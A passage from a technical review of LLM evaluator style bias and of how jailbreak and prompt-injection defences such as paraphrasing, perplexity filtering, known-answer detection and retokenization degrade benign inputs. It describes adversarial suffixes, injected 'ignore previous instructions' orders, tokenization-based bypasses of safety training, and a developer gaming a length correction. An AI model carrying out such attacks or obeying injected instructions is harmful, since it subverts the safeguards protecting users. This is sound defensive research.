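The coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the regression. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient then included part of the effect of length. Each coefficient therefore depends on which other features are in the regression, and none of them isolates its feature's effect on votes.

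Arena, the company that grew out of the LMSYS project, still uses this method. According to its *FAQ*, its ranking takes extra features into account to control for style. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without the control, and it released the code as *Arena-Rank* under its earlier name, LMArena. In August 2025 it made the ranking without style control the default for search, because it had noticed that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

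### How a correction can remove real quality

These corrections go wrong when the better answers are also the longer ones. Imagine an evaluator that ignores length and counts only correct, relevant facts. Each extra fact adds 0.5 to the number inside σ and takes 50 tokens to state. Model A's lead over model B varies across three equally common types of question:

| Extra facts in A's answer | Extra tokens | A's chance of winning |
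|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 73% |
| 4 | 200 | 88% |

Model A deserves its average win rate of 70%. But a regression that includes length in tokens and leaves out facts fits these numbers perfectly, with a coefficient of 0.01 per token and no difference in strength between the models. Setting the length term to zero then gives A a win rate of 50%, which removes its whole advantage even though the evaluator had no length bias.

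In a sense, 50% is the right answer to the hypothetical question, since A would lose its extra facts if it had to write as briefly as B, but most people don't use a leaderboard to answer that question. LMSYS acknowledge the problem, noting that writing out an explanation on a reasoning question can make an answer both longer and better. The regression by Hou and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice, because length had no significant effect on human researchers' choices once the regression included unique content.

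Scale AI's leaderboard, which controls for loading time as well as length and markdown, may show the same problem. The loading-time control alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to fourth, and its slower "thinking" version, which reasons before it answers, from second to seventh. But users favoured the thinking versions of Claude on difficult prompts, so the control probably removes some credit for better reasoning. With all three controls, the thinking version came third.

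A developer could also exploit a correction. As a test, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all the losses then came from very short answers, so the regression attributed them to length. The correction raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues now penalise large values of the length coefficient φ, so that the regression attributes bad results to the model's weakness before attributing them to length. This lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

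### Changing how the evaluator reaches its verdict

Instead of correcting the scores, Soumik changed the grading procedure. A simple prompt served as the starting point, and the main alternatives were:

- a rubric, on which the evaluator scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5 before giving a verdict
- step-by-step analysis before the verdict
- judging in both orders, with a tie recorded if the verdicts differ
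- a combined procedure that uses the rubric and the analysis in one prompt and runs it in both orders.

Soumik compared the verdicts with human labels on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chatbot questions. The table shows the change from the simple prompt to the combined procedure. Soumik reports the markdown figure under the combined procedure for only three models.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
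|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 0.68 → 0.73 | −0.12 → +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | – | +0.24 → +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | 0.40 → 0.35 | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | – | −0.04 → +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | 0.76 → 0.74 | +0.40 → +0.32 |

Claude's agreement with people rose by 11.5 points, the largest gain on MT-Bench, but its preference for markdown did not fall. Four of the five evaluators also shifted towards preferring longer answers. Higher agreement is therefore not evidence that style bias has fallen.

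Some of the gains probably come from ties. People called 97 of the 400 pairs a tie, but Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 17 a tie with the simple prompt, so it could agree with them on at most 80% of the pairs. With the combined procedure, it called 65 a tie. More ties can't explain Claude's gain, because Claude's ties fell from 98 to 50.

One answer is always better in LLMBar, so a tie is always wrong. Judging in both orders, with no other change, lowered the accuracy of all five evaluators on it by between 1.5 and 11.1 points. Judging in both orders is therefore a good choice only when many answers really are equal.

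Analysis before the verdict did more to reduce the preference for markdown, which fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's accuracy on LLMBar also rose from 74% to 87%, which suggests it became better at rejecting superficially attractive answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed at 83.5%, so a weaker preference for markdown doesn't always make an evaluator more accurate. Both models still strongly preferred markdown, and the analysis step also shifted Claude's and GPT-4o's verdicts towards longer answers.

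### Scoring each quality separately

A single overall verdict doesn't show how much weight the evaluator gave to layout. Wu and Aji therefore propose rating answers on several qualities, such as accuracy, without combining the ratings. They found that this improved LLM evaluators' judgements, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers.

If an evaluator scores each quality separately, whoever uses the grade can decide which qualities count. Suppose an evaluator gives an essay 8 for accuracy and 4 for layout. A physics teacher can use the 8 and ignore the 4, while someone teaching report writing might average them to get 6. By choosing the weights, each teacher explicitly decides how much style can legitimately affect the grade.

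Scoring accuracy separately from style works only if layout doesn't affect the accuracy score. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that such effects are common, since rhetoric changed the scores for feasibility as well as clarity. How the scores are used also matters more than how many there are. Soumik's rubric included five scores but left the evaluator free to choose its overall verdict, and agreement with people changed by between −1.0 and +2.2 points. If a program had calculated the verdict from the accuracy score alone, layout could have influenced it only through that score. A developer can test whether it does by changing the layout of some texts and checking whether their accuracy scores change.

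### Telling the evaluator about the style

Ji and colleagues tried giving the evaluator a note about a text's style along with the original, unchanged text. The note comes from their small model, SciStyleExtractor, which takes in a scientific idea and outputs the type of style, how far the wording departs from a neutral presentation, and an instruction about bias. For a wordy text, the note might label the style as verbose and instruct the evaluator not to reward elaboration.

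To train the extractor, Ji and colleagues ran the same evaluator twice on each text, once with an ideal style note and once with the extractor's note. They then adjusted the extractor to reduce

KL( P_ideal ‖ P_extractor )

where each P is the evaluator's probability distribution over its outputs. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The evaluator itself doesn't change, so a developer can use the method with a model that they can't retrain, provided they have another one to train the extractor on.

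The table gives averages for the same four general-purpose models as before. A good evaluator has a low style index (SBI). It also has a high SRR, the rate at which it recognises better substance, and a high AWR, the rate at which it prefers a strong idea written plainly to a weak one written persuasively.

| Method | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Prompt to consider the influence of style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
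| Style notes from a large untrained LLM | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Style notes from the trained extractor | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

A general warning about style had almost no effect. Notes from an untrained LLM made the style index much worse, perhaps because the evaluators overcorrected and marked down anything described as promotional in the notes. The trained extractor made the evaluators much better at recognizing substance but lowered the style index only slightly.

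That small fall in the index doesn't hold for every evaluator. The index dropped from 0.639 to 0.379 for Qwen3.5-4B and from 0.979 to 0.624 for Llama-3.1-8B, but rose from 0.278 to 0.506 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.369 to 0.494 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A wider spread of scores would also raise the index, so the two larger models may not have become more biased. Qwen3.5-27B's rate of recognising better substance rose from 0.457 to 0.883, which would happen if it stopped giving so many versions the same score.

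SciStyleExtractor seems to help evaluators tell good ideas from bad ones, but there is little evidence that it separates style from substance. This improvement may not fully carry over to other texts. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the altered versions in the benchmark, and if the training examples came from the same process, the extractor could have learned the traces that this process leaves in hollow or flawed texts. A test on flawed proposals written by people would show whether that happened.

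### Features that nobody listed

All of these methods depend on someone knowing in advance what to look for:

| Method | What it needs in advance | What happens with an unlisted style feature |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical correction | A list of measurable features, and many comparisons | Its effect counts as the model's strength or as the effect of a listed feature |
| Analysis before the verdict | No list of features | It can still affect the analysis and the verdict |
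| Separate scores | A list of the qualities that matter | It can spill over into the scores for those qualities |
| SciStyleExtractor | Examples of each style, with ideal notes | The note may name the wrong style or none |

Chatbot Arena's first version of style control covered only length and markdown, so it counted the effect of a cheerful tone as part of a model's strength. When newer models began to write more emotionally, Arena added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the regression. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick then dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

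Suppose that emojis add δ to the number inside σ and that model A uses them in every answer. If the regression leaves emojis out, its estimate of A's strength will be about β_A + δ. Including them can correct this, but not if A is the only model that ever uses emojis. The votes would then be the same whether A is strong or is weak but liked for its emojis, and no regression could tell which is true. Someone would have to collect new votes on A's answers with the emojis removed.

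Other unlisted effects may have nothing to do with the text. In May 2026 Arena reported that, in votes cast mid-conversation, models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers. Arena added a term for this to its regression, but only after noticing the pattern in its data.

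## What does paraphrasing do to benign inputs?

A paraphrasing defence can harm benign inputs in two ways. The paraphraser sometimes changes an input's meaning, and the protected model sometimes answers differently even when the meaning is the same.

### The defence as first tested

Jain and colleagues placed ChatGPT, in its 2023 version gpt-3.5-turbo, in front of the model they wanted to protect. The defence has three steps:

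1. A prompt arrives, with or without an adversarial suffix.
2. ChatGPT receives the instruction "paraphrase the following sentences:" and the prompt. It writes at most 100 tokens, at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, so the same prompt can come out differently each time.
3. The protected model receives only the paraphrase and answers it.

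In one test, the prompt asked for a script to hijack a self-driving car and ended with a gibberish suffix. ChatGPT's paraphrase kept the request and dropped the gibberish, and the protected model refused.

| Model | Attack success without the defence | With paraphrasing | Same requests with no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

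Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It hardly helped Alpaca, which complied with 95% of the harmful requests even without a suffix. Alpaca's compliance rate fell a little because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request, so an attacker also has to get past the paraphraser's safety training.

Jain and colleagues measured the harm to benign inputs by paraphrasing the harmless instructions in AlpacaEval. Performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco. It isn't clear whether these are percentage points or shares of the original score. Vicuna's win rate without a defence was 54.4%, so its win rate with paraphrasing would be about 44% on the first reading and about 49% on the second. As with any win rate, some of the drop may come from answers being shorter rather than worse.

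These models are very old, and current ones would probably give different numbers, but the ways the defence can fail have changed less.

### Seven tasks without an attack

A prompt injection attack hides instructions in material that a model processes, such as a CV or a web page. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested paraphrasing against such attacks and also measured its effect when there was no attack. GPT-4 paraphrased the data, but not the task instruction, and then carried out the task on the paraphrase. Each task had 100 examples.

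| Task | Scored by | No defence | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting duplicate sentences | accuracy | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Correcting grammar | word overlap (GLEU) | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Detecting hate speech | accuracy | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Deciding whether one sentence implies another | accuracy | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Classifying sentiment | accuracy | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Detecting spam | accuracy | 0.92 | 0.90 |
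| Summarising | word overlap (ROUGE-1) | 0.38 | 0.22 |

The average loss is 0.14, but losses vary widely between tasks. Grammar correction accounts for nearly half of the total. With 100 examples per task, the small changes on duplicate detection, sentiment analysis and spam detection could easily be due to chance.

The two overlap scores are also less informative than they look. Another defence in the same benchmark put the data between quotation marks without changing a word, and it scored 0.00 on grammar correction. So that score can drop sharply even when the sentences are undamaged, perhaps because the format of the reply changes. On summarisation, every defence that Liu and colleagues tried scored between 0.22 and 0.24, including three that left the text unchanged, so the fall in that score is not specific to paraphrasing.

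The harm from paraphrasing is clearest in hate speech detection, where accuracy fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The three defences that left the text unchanged all scored 0.88. The drop is probably because GPT-4 softened the abusive language or declined to repeat it, which would remove the evidence the classifier needed.

Although paraphrasing harmed benign inputs, it gave substantial but incomplete protection against attacks. Under the strongest attack, GPT-4's average score on the attacker's task fell from 0.75 to 0.21 with paraphrasing.

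### How a paraphraser damages a harmless prompt

Some paraphrasers answer the prompt instead of restating it. Jain and colleagues saw ChatGPT do this occasionally. If the user asks for the capital of Australia, the protected model may receive "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Given a statement instead of a question, Vicuna typically thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspect that this accounts for part of the loss on AlpacaEval.

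A paraphraser can also refuse, and the protected model then receives the refusal as its input. Refusals seem rare on ordinary questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini refused to paraphrase 31 of about 53,000 exam questions, typically because of explicit content. Refusals are probably more common on medical, legal or security questions that sound dangerous.

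Long inputs may not fit within the paraphraser's output limit. A limit of 100 tokens allows roughly 75 English words, so a paraphraser given an 800-word document will either stop in the first tenth of it or have to summarise. A developer can raise the limit, but the paraphraser then has to generate about as much text as the user wrote, which takes time and money and gives it more opportunities to make a mistake.

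Paraphrasing can change details that need to stay exact. A paraphraser may turn "at least 18" into "over 18", replace a drug's brand name with the wrong generic one, or describe a piece of code in words. It may also drop a required format. If a user asks for "a JSON object with the keys name and dob" and the paraphrase asks for "structured data with the person's name and date of birth", a program that expects the key "dob" will fail if the model names it something else. Jain and colleagues suspect that paraphrasing does more harm to prompts that include worked examples. Such examples teach the model a pattern, and a paraphraser that rewords each one differently may break it.

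Instructions to preserve details only partly prevent paraphrasing from changing the content. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) used a paraphrasing prompt that required the model to keep all numbers, units and names. It also used a program to reject rewrites that were too short, but manual inspection still found paraphrases that added or omitted information.

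The damage is hardest to avoid when the task is about the wording itself. Suppose a user writes "Correct the grammar: He go to school." The paraphraser could produce any of these:

| Paraphrase | What the protected model can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Fix the grammar in this sentence: He go to school." | Correct the sentence, as the user wanted |
| "Fix the grammar in this sentence: He goes to school." | Report that there is nothing to correct |
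| "He goes to school." | Reply to a remark about someone's schooling |

In the second case, the paraphraser corrects the mistake the user was asking about, so the model wrongly tells the user that their sentence has none. A more capable paraphraser may be no safer, because it has learned to write correct English.

Liu and colleagues paraphrased only the data, which leaves the instruction intact but can still change the sentence a model is asked to correct. If "He go to school" is paraphrased as "He attends school", the model will return "He attends school". This is correct English, but it scores very low on an overlap metric because it shares no pair of neighbouring words with the reference, "He goes to school". The same problem affects other tasks that depend on the original wording, including proofreading, counting letters, explaining a pun, judging tone and grading an essay's prose.

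### Lost meaning and sensitivity to wording

In all of these cases the paraphrase has lost something that the task needed, so even a perfect model would fail. A model can also fail on a faithful paraphrase because its answer depends on the question's wording. A better paraphraser would fix the first problem, but the second requires a protected model that is less sensitive to wording.

A fall in accuracy combines the two. If a share L of paraphrases lose the meaning, then roughly

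total loss = L × (loss on damaged questions) + (1 − L) × (loss on faithful paraphrases)

Suppose a model answers 94% of the original questions correctly, 5% of the paraphrases are damaged, and the model gets all of those wrong. Damage alone then lowers accuracy by 4.7 points, even if the model is insensitive to wording. So a study that measures sensitivity to wording has to check its paraphrases carefully.

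A drop in score on a well-known benchmark could overstate how much paraphrasing harms real users, because the model may have memorised the questions and answers during training. Rewording a question would then remove an advantage that the model doesn't have on ordinary prompts.

### Benchmarks in new words

Lunardi and colleagues gave 34 models the questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in their original wording and in five paraphrases, keeping the answer options the same. Depending on the benchmark, models gave more than one answer across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions on average. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, 28 of the models scored higher on the original questions than on the paraphrases, five scored about the same and one scored lower. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.9 on every benchmark.

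Some of these losses may come from the paraphrasing prompt, in which Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations and complete sentence fragments. Exam questions often use negation, as in "Which option is *not* true?", and in HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, the model must choose the right continuation of an unfinished passage. A paraphraser that completes the passage could spoil the question. Lunardi and colleagues checked the paraphrases indirectly, through the pattern of the models' answers, and left manual checks for later work.

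Their results also show that, among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. The five weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. That would happen if they chose the same option every time, which would also make them perfectly consistent.

Navarro Carranza found that paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points on about 600 school science questions from the ARC benchmark. Two models, each with 7 billion parameters, took turns paraphrasing the questions for the other to answer. Mistral's accuracy on the easier questions fell from 84% to 74%, and Qwen2.5's from 90% to 84%. Paraphrasing also corrected some wrong answers, but less often than it introduced errors. The paraphrasers were small, and some of their rewrites changed the content, so a strong paraphraser would probably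 cause smaller losses.

Training can make a model less sensitive to wording. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, collected questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered reliably in some wordings but not in others, then measured how much each model's accuracy on a question varied across three wordings. Converted from Choi's logarithmic scale, the average standard deviation on general knowledge was 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 0.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama-3.1-8B's figure is inflated because Choi chose questions that this model answered inconsistently. Choi then trained Llama-3.1-8B to restate each question, paraphrase it and check that its answer stayed the same. The standard deviation fell to 0.16, and accuracy rose from 78.1% to 79.8%. On mathematics, the same training also made the model more consistent, but accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%.

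### How an unchanged average can hide many flips

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked their paraphrases more strictly. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. A program discarded those too close to the original, and two automatic checks removed those that seemed to change the meaning. On about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed with this procedure 92 to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Thirteen models then answered every version without random sampling, so a changed answer could not come from random token choice.

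Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points and never by more than 7.3, but individual answers changed much more often. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the model's result for the original wording differs from its most common result across all wordings. This rate exceeded 23% in two cases, both with small Qwen models.

GPT-4o's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, show how this can happen. These counts follow from the percentages that Faghih and colleagues report for 396 questions:

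| | Right on most wordings | Not right on most wordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 199 | 25 | 224 |
| Not right on the original | 24 | 148 | 172 |
| Total | 223 | 173 | 396 |

GPT-4o lost 25 right answers and gained 24, so its accuracy fell by a single question, from 56.6% to 56.3%. Yet 49 questions, or 12.4%, changed between right and not right. In general:

change in accuracy = (gained − lost) / total

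flip rate = (gained + lost) / total

The change in accuracy can be zero at any flip rate, as long as the gains equal the losses.

The mismatch rate for the same test is 16.4%, which is higher than the flip rate because it uses three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. If a model answers one wording incorrectly and says "I don't know" to another, that counts as a mismatch, although neither answer was correct. Qwen3-1.7B had a mismatch rate of 23.1% on TruthfulQA but a flip rate of 11.4%. It lost 22 correct answers and gained 22, so its accuracy did not change. Those 44 changes were about half of its mismatches, and the rest were between incorrect and not attempted.

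Flips in both directions make a system less dependable, though they don't lower its average quality. If the paraphraser samples at random, a user could ask the same question twice and get one right answer and one wrong one. The flips also mean that a developer who measures only average accuracy can't tell a defence that changes no answers from one that changes an eighth of them.

The most common result over many wordings is also a generous measure for a defence, which sends the model only one paraphrase. Average accuracy over all the wordings is closer to what a user would experience. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was clearly lower:

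| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | Most common result | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 89.2% | 93.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.2% | 88.9% | 92.4% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.8% | 71.4% | 74.5% | 13.7% |

Damaged paraphrases could explain much of the gap for the first three models. One bad paraphrase among eight lowers the average but leaves the most common result unchanged. Annotators also disagreed with the automatic checks most often on GSM8K (7.6% of cases), and changing a single number can ruin a mathematics problem.

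A stricter check supports this explanation. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, the mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3-8B. Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is. That is right for the weaker models, but for the stronger ones, a good part of the apparent sensitivity to wording on this benchmark may have come from paraphrases that lost some of the original meaning.

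Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more consistent. On a set of harder mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B with reasoning answered every original question correctly, and its most common result across the wordings was wrong on only 2.1% of the questions. Even strong models were less consistent on factual questions. GPT-4.1 had a mismatch rate of 13.9% on SimpleQA, a set of short and often obscure questions. None of these models is among the strongest in use at the end of 2026.

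### Paraphrasing as a help

A model sometimes gets a question wrong but answers it correctly when it is reworded. Faghih and colleagues therefore tried self-paraphrasing, in which a model writes several paraphrases of a question and then answers using all of them. On part of SimpleQA, six of the seven models answered more questions correctly with this method.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
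|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

Much of this gain came from attempting more questions. GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose by 3 points, but its share of incorrect answers rose by nearly 29, and its accuracy on attempted questions fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4o, the only model to give fewer correct answers, attempted fewer questions, and its accuracy on those rose from 45% to 49%. Only GPT-4.1's result looks like a real, if small, improvement, because it gave more correct answers with almost no increase in incorrect ones.

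This form of self-paraphrasing also can't work as a defence, because it keeps the original question in the prompt and the model would still process any adversarial suffix in it. But keeping the original probably makes the method safer on benign inputs, since a bad paraphrase then adds a distraction without removing any information.

### Newer defences and stronger models

Recent studies of defences seldom measure how much paraphrasing harms a strong model's performance when there is no attack. Mia, Wu and colleagues (*SoK*, 2026) compared defences on two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found that a defence's effectiveness depended heavily on the model and the attack. They also found that defences could substantially slow a system down, make its answers less useful and cause it to refuse harmless requests.

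A study by Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, seems to show the opposite. The attacks in it were false conclusions written to look like part of a financial, legal or general document, as well as blunt orders to ignore previous instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased each document before another model used it. The share of legitimate tasks completed rose for all three models:

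| Model using the document | No defence | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.2% | 78.3% |

Every document in these tests contained an attack, so the figures don't measure harm to benign inputs. Without the defence, Llama failed on 45 of 180 documents. Of those failures, 39 were refusals, presumably triggered by something suspicious in the document. Paraphrasing removed the refusals. A clean document would be unlikely to trigger a refusal, so paraphrasing it would help little.

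The same data are weak evidence that paraphrasing also causes errors. With paraphrasing, Llama's incorrect answers rose from 6 to 22 and Gemini's from 19 to 28, while Claude Haiku's fell from 10 to 5. Some of Llama's extra errors surely come from documents that it had previously refused to process. Others may come from information that the paraphrase dropped, since Pai notes that the paraphrased documents contain less than the originals. Running the same tasks on clean documents would show whether paraphrasing harms performance on benign inputs.

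For larger models, the closest evidence concerns other defences. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) reports results without an attack for gpt-oss-120b, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B. Repeating the user's prompt, or marking off untrusted text, improved task completion by 10 to 13% on the first two models and reduced it by 3 to 7% on Qwen3-32B. The paper also notes that extra processing by an LLM can introduce mistakes when there is no attack to remove. Paraphrasing adds such a step, so it probably does at least a little harm on a strong model, but these results don't show how much.

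### Paraphrasing only suspicious inputs

Jain and colleagues recommend combining paraphrasing with a detector, so that most users' prompts reach the model unchanged.

Their windowed perplexity filter divides a prompt into chunks of 10 tokens and flags it if the perplexity of any chunk exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest value found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. Averaged over five models, the filter flagged 8.9% of the harmless AlpacaEval instructions. The expected cost of selective paraphrasing is

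average loss = share of prompts flagged × average loss on flagged prompts

If paraphrasing lowers performance by 10 points on the flagged prompts, the average loss is 0.089 × 10, or about 0.9 points, compared with 10 points if every prompt is paraphrased.

This estimate assumes that flagged prompts suffer as much as the average prompt. They may well suffer more. Code, rare names, chemical formulas, foreign words and spelling mistakes can all raise a prompt's perplexity. Those are the things a paraphraser is most likely to alter, and a user who wants help with spelling mistakes needs them left in place. The share of flagged prompts also depends on the model that calculates the perplexity:

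| Case | Share flagged | Loss on flagged prompts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five models | 8.9% | 10 points | 0.9 points |
| Vicuna's own figures | 14.8% | 10 points | 1.5 points |
| Guanaco's own figures | 16.2% | 15 points | 2.4 points |
| Average filter, but flagged prompts suffer three times as much | 8.9% | 30 points | 2.7 points |

These losses are all much smaller than the loss from paraphrasing everything, so selective paraphrasing is worthwhile for short instructions like those in AlpacaEval. Long documents would be flagged more often, because one unusual chunk is enough to flag the whole text. If each chunk independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the filter would flag about 10% of prompts with 100 tokens and 63% of those with 1,000. A developer who processes long documents would need to raise the threshold or paraphrase only the suspicious chunk.

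The saving also depends on the detector catching the attacks. Optimised gibberish is easy to catch, but an injected instruction in ordinary English is harder because it has low perplexity. Liu and colleagues set their filters to flag at most about 1% of clean texts. The windowed version missed between 40% and 99% of the injected texts, depending on the task, and those texts would reach the model unparaphrased.

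Known-answer detection did better in the same benchmark. It prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the reply doesn't contain the key, the text probably includes an instruction that the model followed instead. Against the strongest attack, this method missed at most 12% of injected texts on any task, and it raised false alarms on 1% of clean texts on average, so selective paraphrasing would do very little harm to benign inputs. But it was unreliable against some simpler attacks. When the user's task was grammar correction, it missed between 53% and 86% of the injected texts for three of the four simpler attacks.

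## What do retokenization and token substitution do to benign inputs?

Retokenization splits an input into different tokens but keeps every character, so any loss in performance comes from the model's sensitivity to how the text is split. Token substitution changes the characters themselves, so it may also remove a word the model needs, which even a perfect model could only guess.

### Splitting one word at random

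Byte-pair encoding builds up a word from its characters by applying merges in a fixed order. Suppose a tokenizer has learned these seven merges:

s+t, i+n, in+g, u+d, st+ud, stud+y, study+ing

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with "studying" as eight letters and joins them into one token after seven merges. BPE-dropout, which Jain and colleagues used, skips each merge with probability p.

| Merge skipped | Resulting tokens |
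|---|---|
| None | studying |
| study+ing | study, ing |
| in+g | study, in, g |
| st+ud | st, ud, y, ing |
| All seven | s, t, u, d, y, i, n, g |

Skipping one merge can block later ones. If "in" and "g" stay apart, the last merge has no "ing" to use. When the skip probability p is 0.4 and each of the seven merges gets a single chance, the word stays whole 0.6^7 of the time, or about 3%. Actual software may retry a skipped merge, so its figure would differ. Setting p to 0 gives the canonical tokenization, and setting it to 1 gives single characters. Skipping merges also splits the input into more tokens, which use more of the model's context and take more compute to process.

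### The first results

Jain and colleagues tried several dropout rates and found that 0.4 worked best against attacks on Vicuna and Guanaco. They used AlpacaEval to measure the effect on harmless instructions, and also measured how often each model complied with harmful requests that had no adversarial suffix.

| Model | Win rate, canonical | Win rate, 0.4 dropout | Complied with harmful requests, canonical | Complied, 0.4 dropout |
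|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 54.41% | 47.64% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 53.23% | 48.94% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon-7B | – | – | 78% | 73% |

The win rates fell by about 7 and 4 points. Even without an attack, the defence also made Vicuna slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. Jain and colleagues think these models learned to refuse properly tokenized requests and are worse at refusing the same requests when the tokens are broken up. Falcon moved in the opposite direction, so this is weak evidence for a general effect. But Geh and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker who searches for the right way to split a harmful request can bypass a model's safety training without changing the request's text. A defence that splits at random will rarely find the worst split, so it should do much less damage than that attacker.

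These are results from 2023, on models that were weak even then. Later studies tested newer models on many more tasks.

### Twenty English benchmarks

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng and colleagues (not the group behind MT-Bench) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks with the questions split three ways, into canonical tokens, randomly chosen finer tokens, and single characters. The table shows the share of its original score that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

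| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The first two models held up well even though none of the three had seen such inputs in training. The models that scored highest with canonical tokens also kept the largest share of their scores, which suggests that stronger models are more robust, though three models are too few to establish a trend. Within each model, finer splits generally did more harm.

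The percentage of its original score that a model keeps understates the harm on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses still gets some questions right. OLMo's accuracy on the harder ARC science questions fell from 77.0% to 39.6%, so it kept 51% of its score. But guessing among four options gives 25% on average. OLMo went from 52 points above that level to 14.6 points above it, so it kept only 28% of its margin over guessing.

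OLMo's results also show that a win rate can miss most of the harm. On AlpacaEval, OLMo with random splits had a win rate of 47.9% against the same model with canonical tokens, 2.1 points below an even match. But random splits lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 47.8% on trivia questions and from 73.9% to 50.8% on school mathematics. Many AlpacaEval instructions have no single right answer, and the evaluator may overlook errors in a fluent reply. The modest AlpacaEval losses that Jain and colleagues measured could therefore have hidden larger losses in accuracy.

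### Why chat models can read broken tokens

A base model, which has learned only to continue text, responds very poorly to these inputs. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models a question split into single characters, the replies were full of invented spellings such as "I aam glade" and "haviin gauests", and at most 32% of their words were common English words. Most of the improvement came in the first stage of instruction tuning, when developers train the model on example instructions and replies.

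To find out which part of that training mattered, Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama base model several times, changing one thing each time. Replacing the usual chat format with a plain "Question" and "Answer" made little difference. Running the instruction and reply together with no marker between them cut the share of common words from 79% to 7%. Keeping the chat format but filling both turns with pieces of one continuous text also cut it, to 18%. So the model needs examples in which one turn responds to another, and a format that separates the two.

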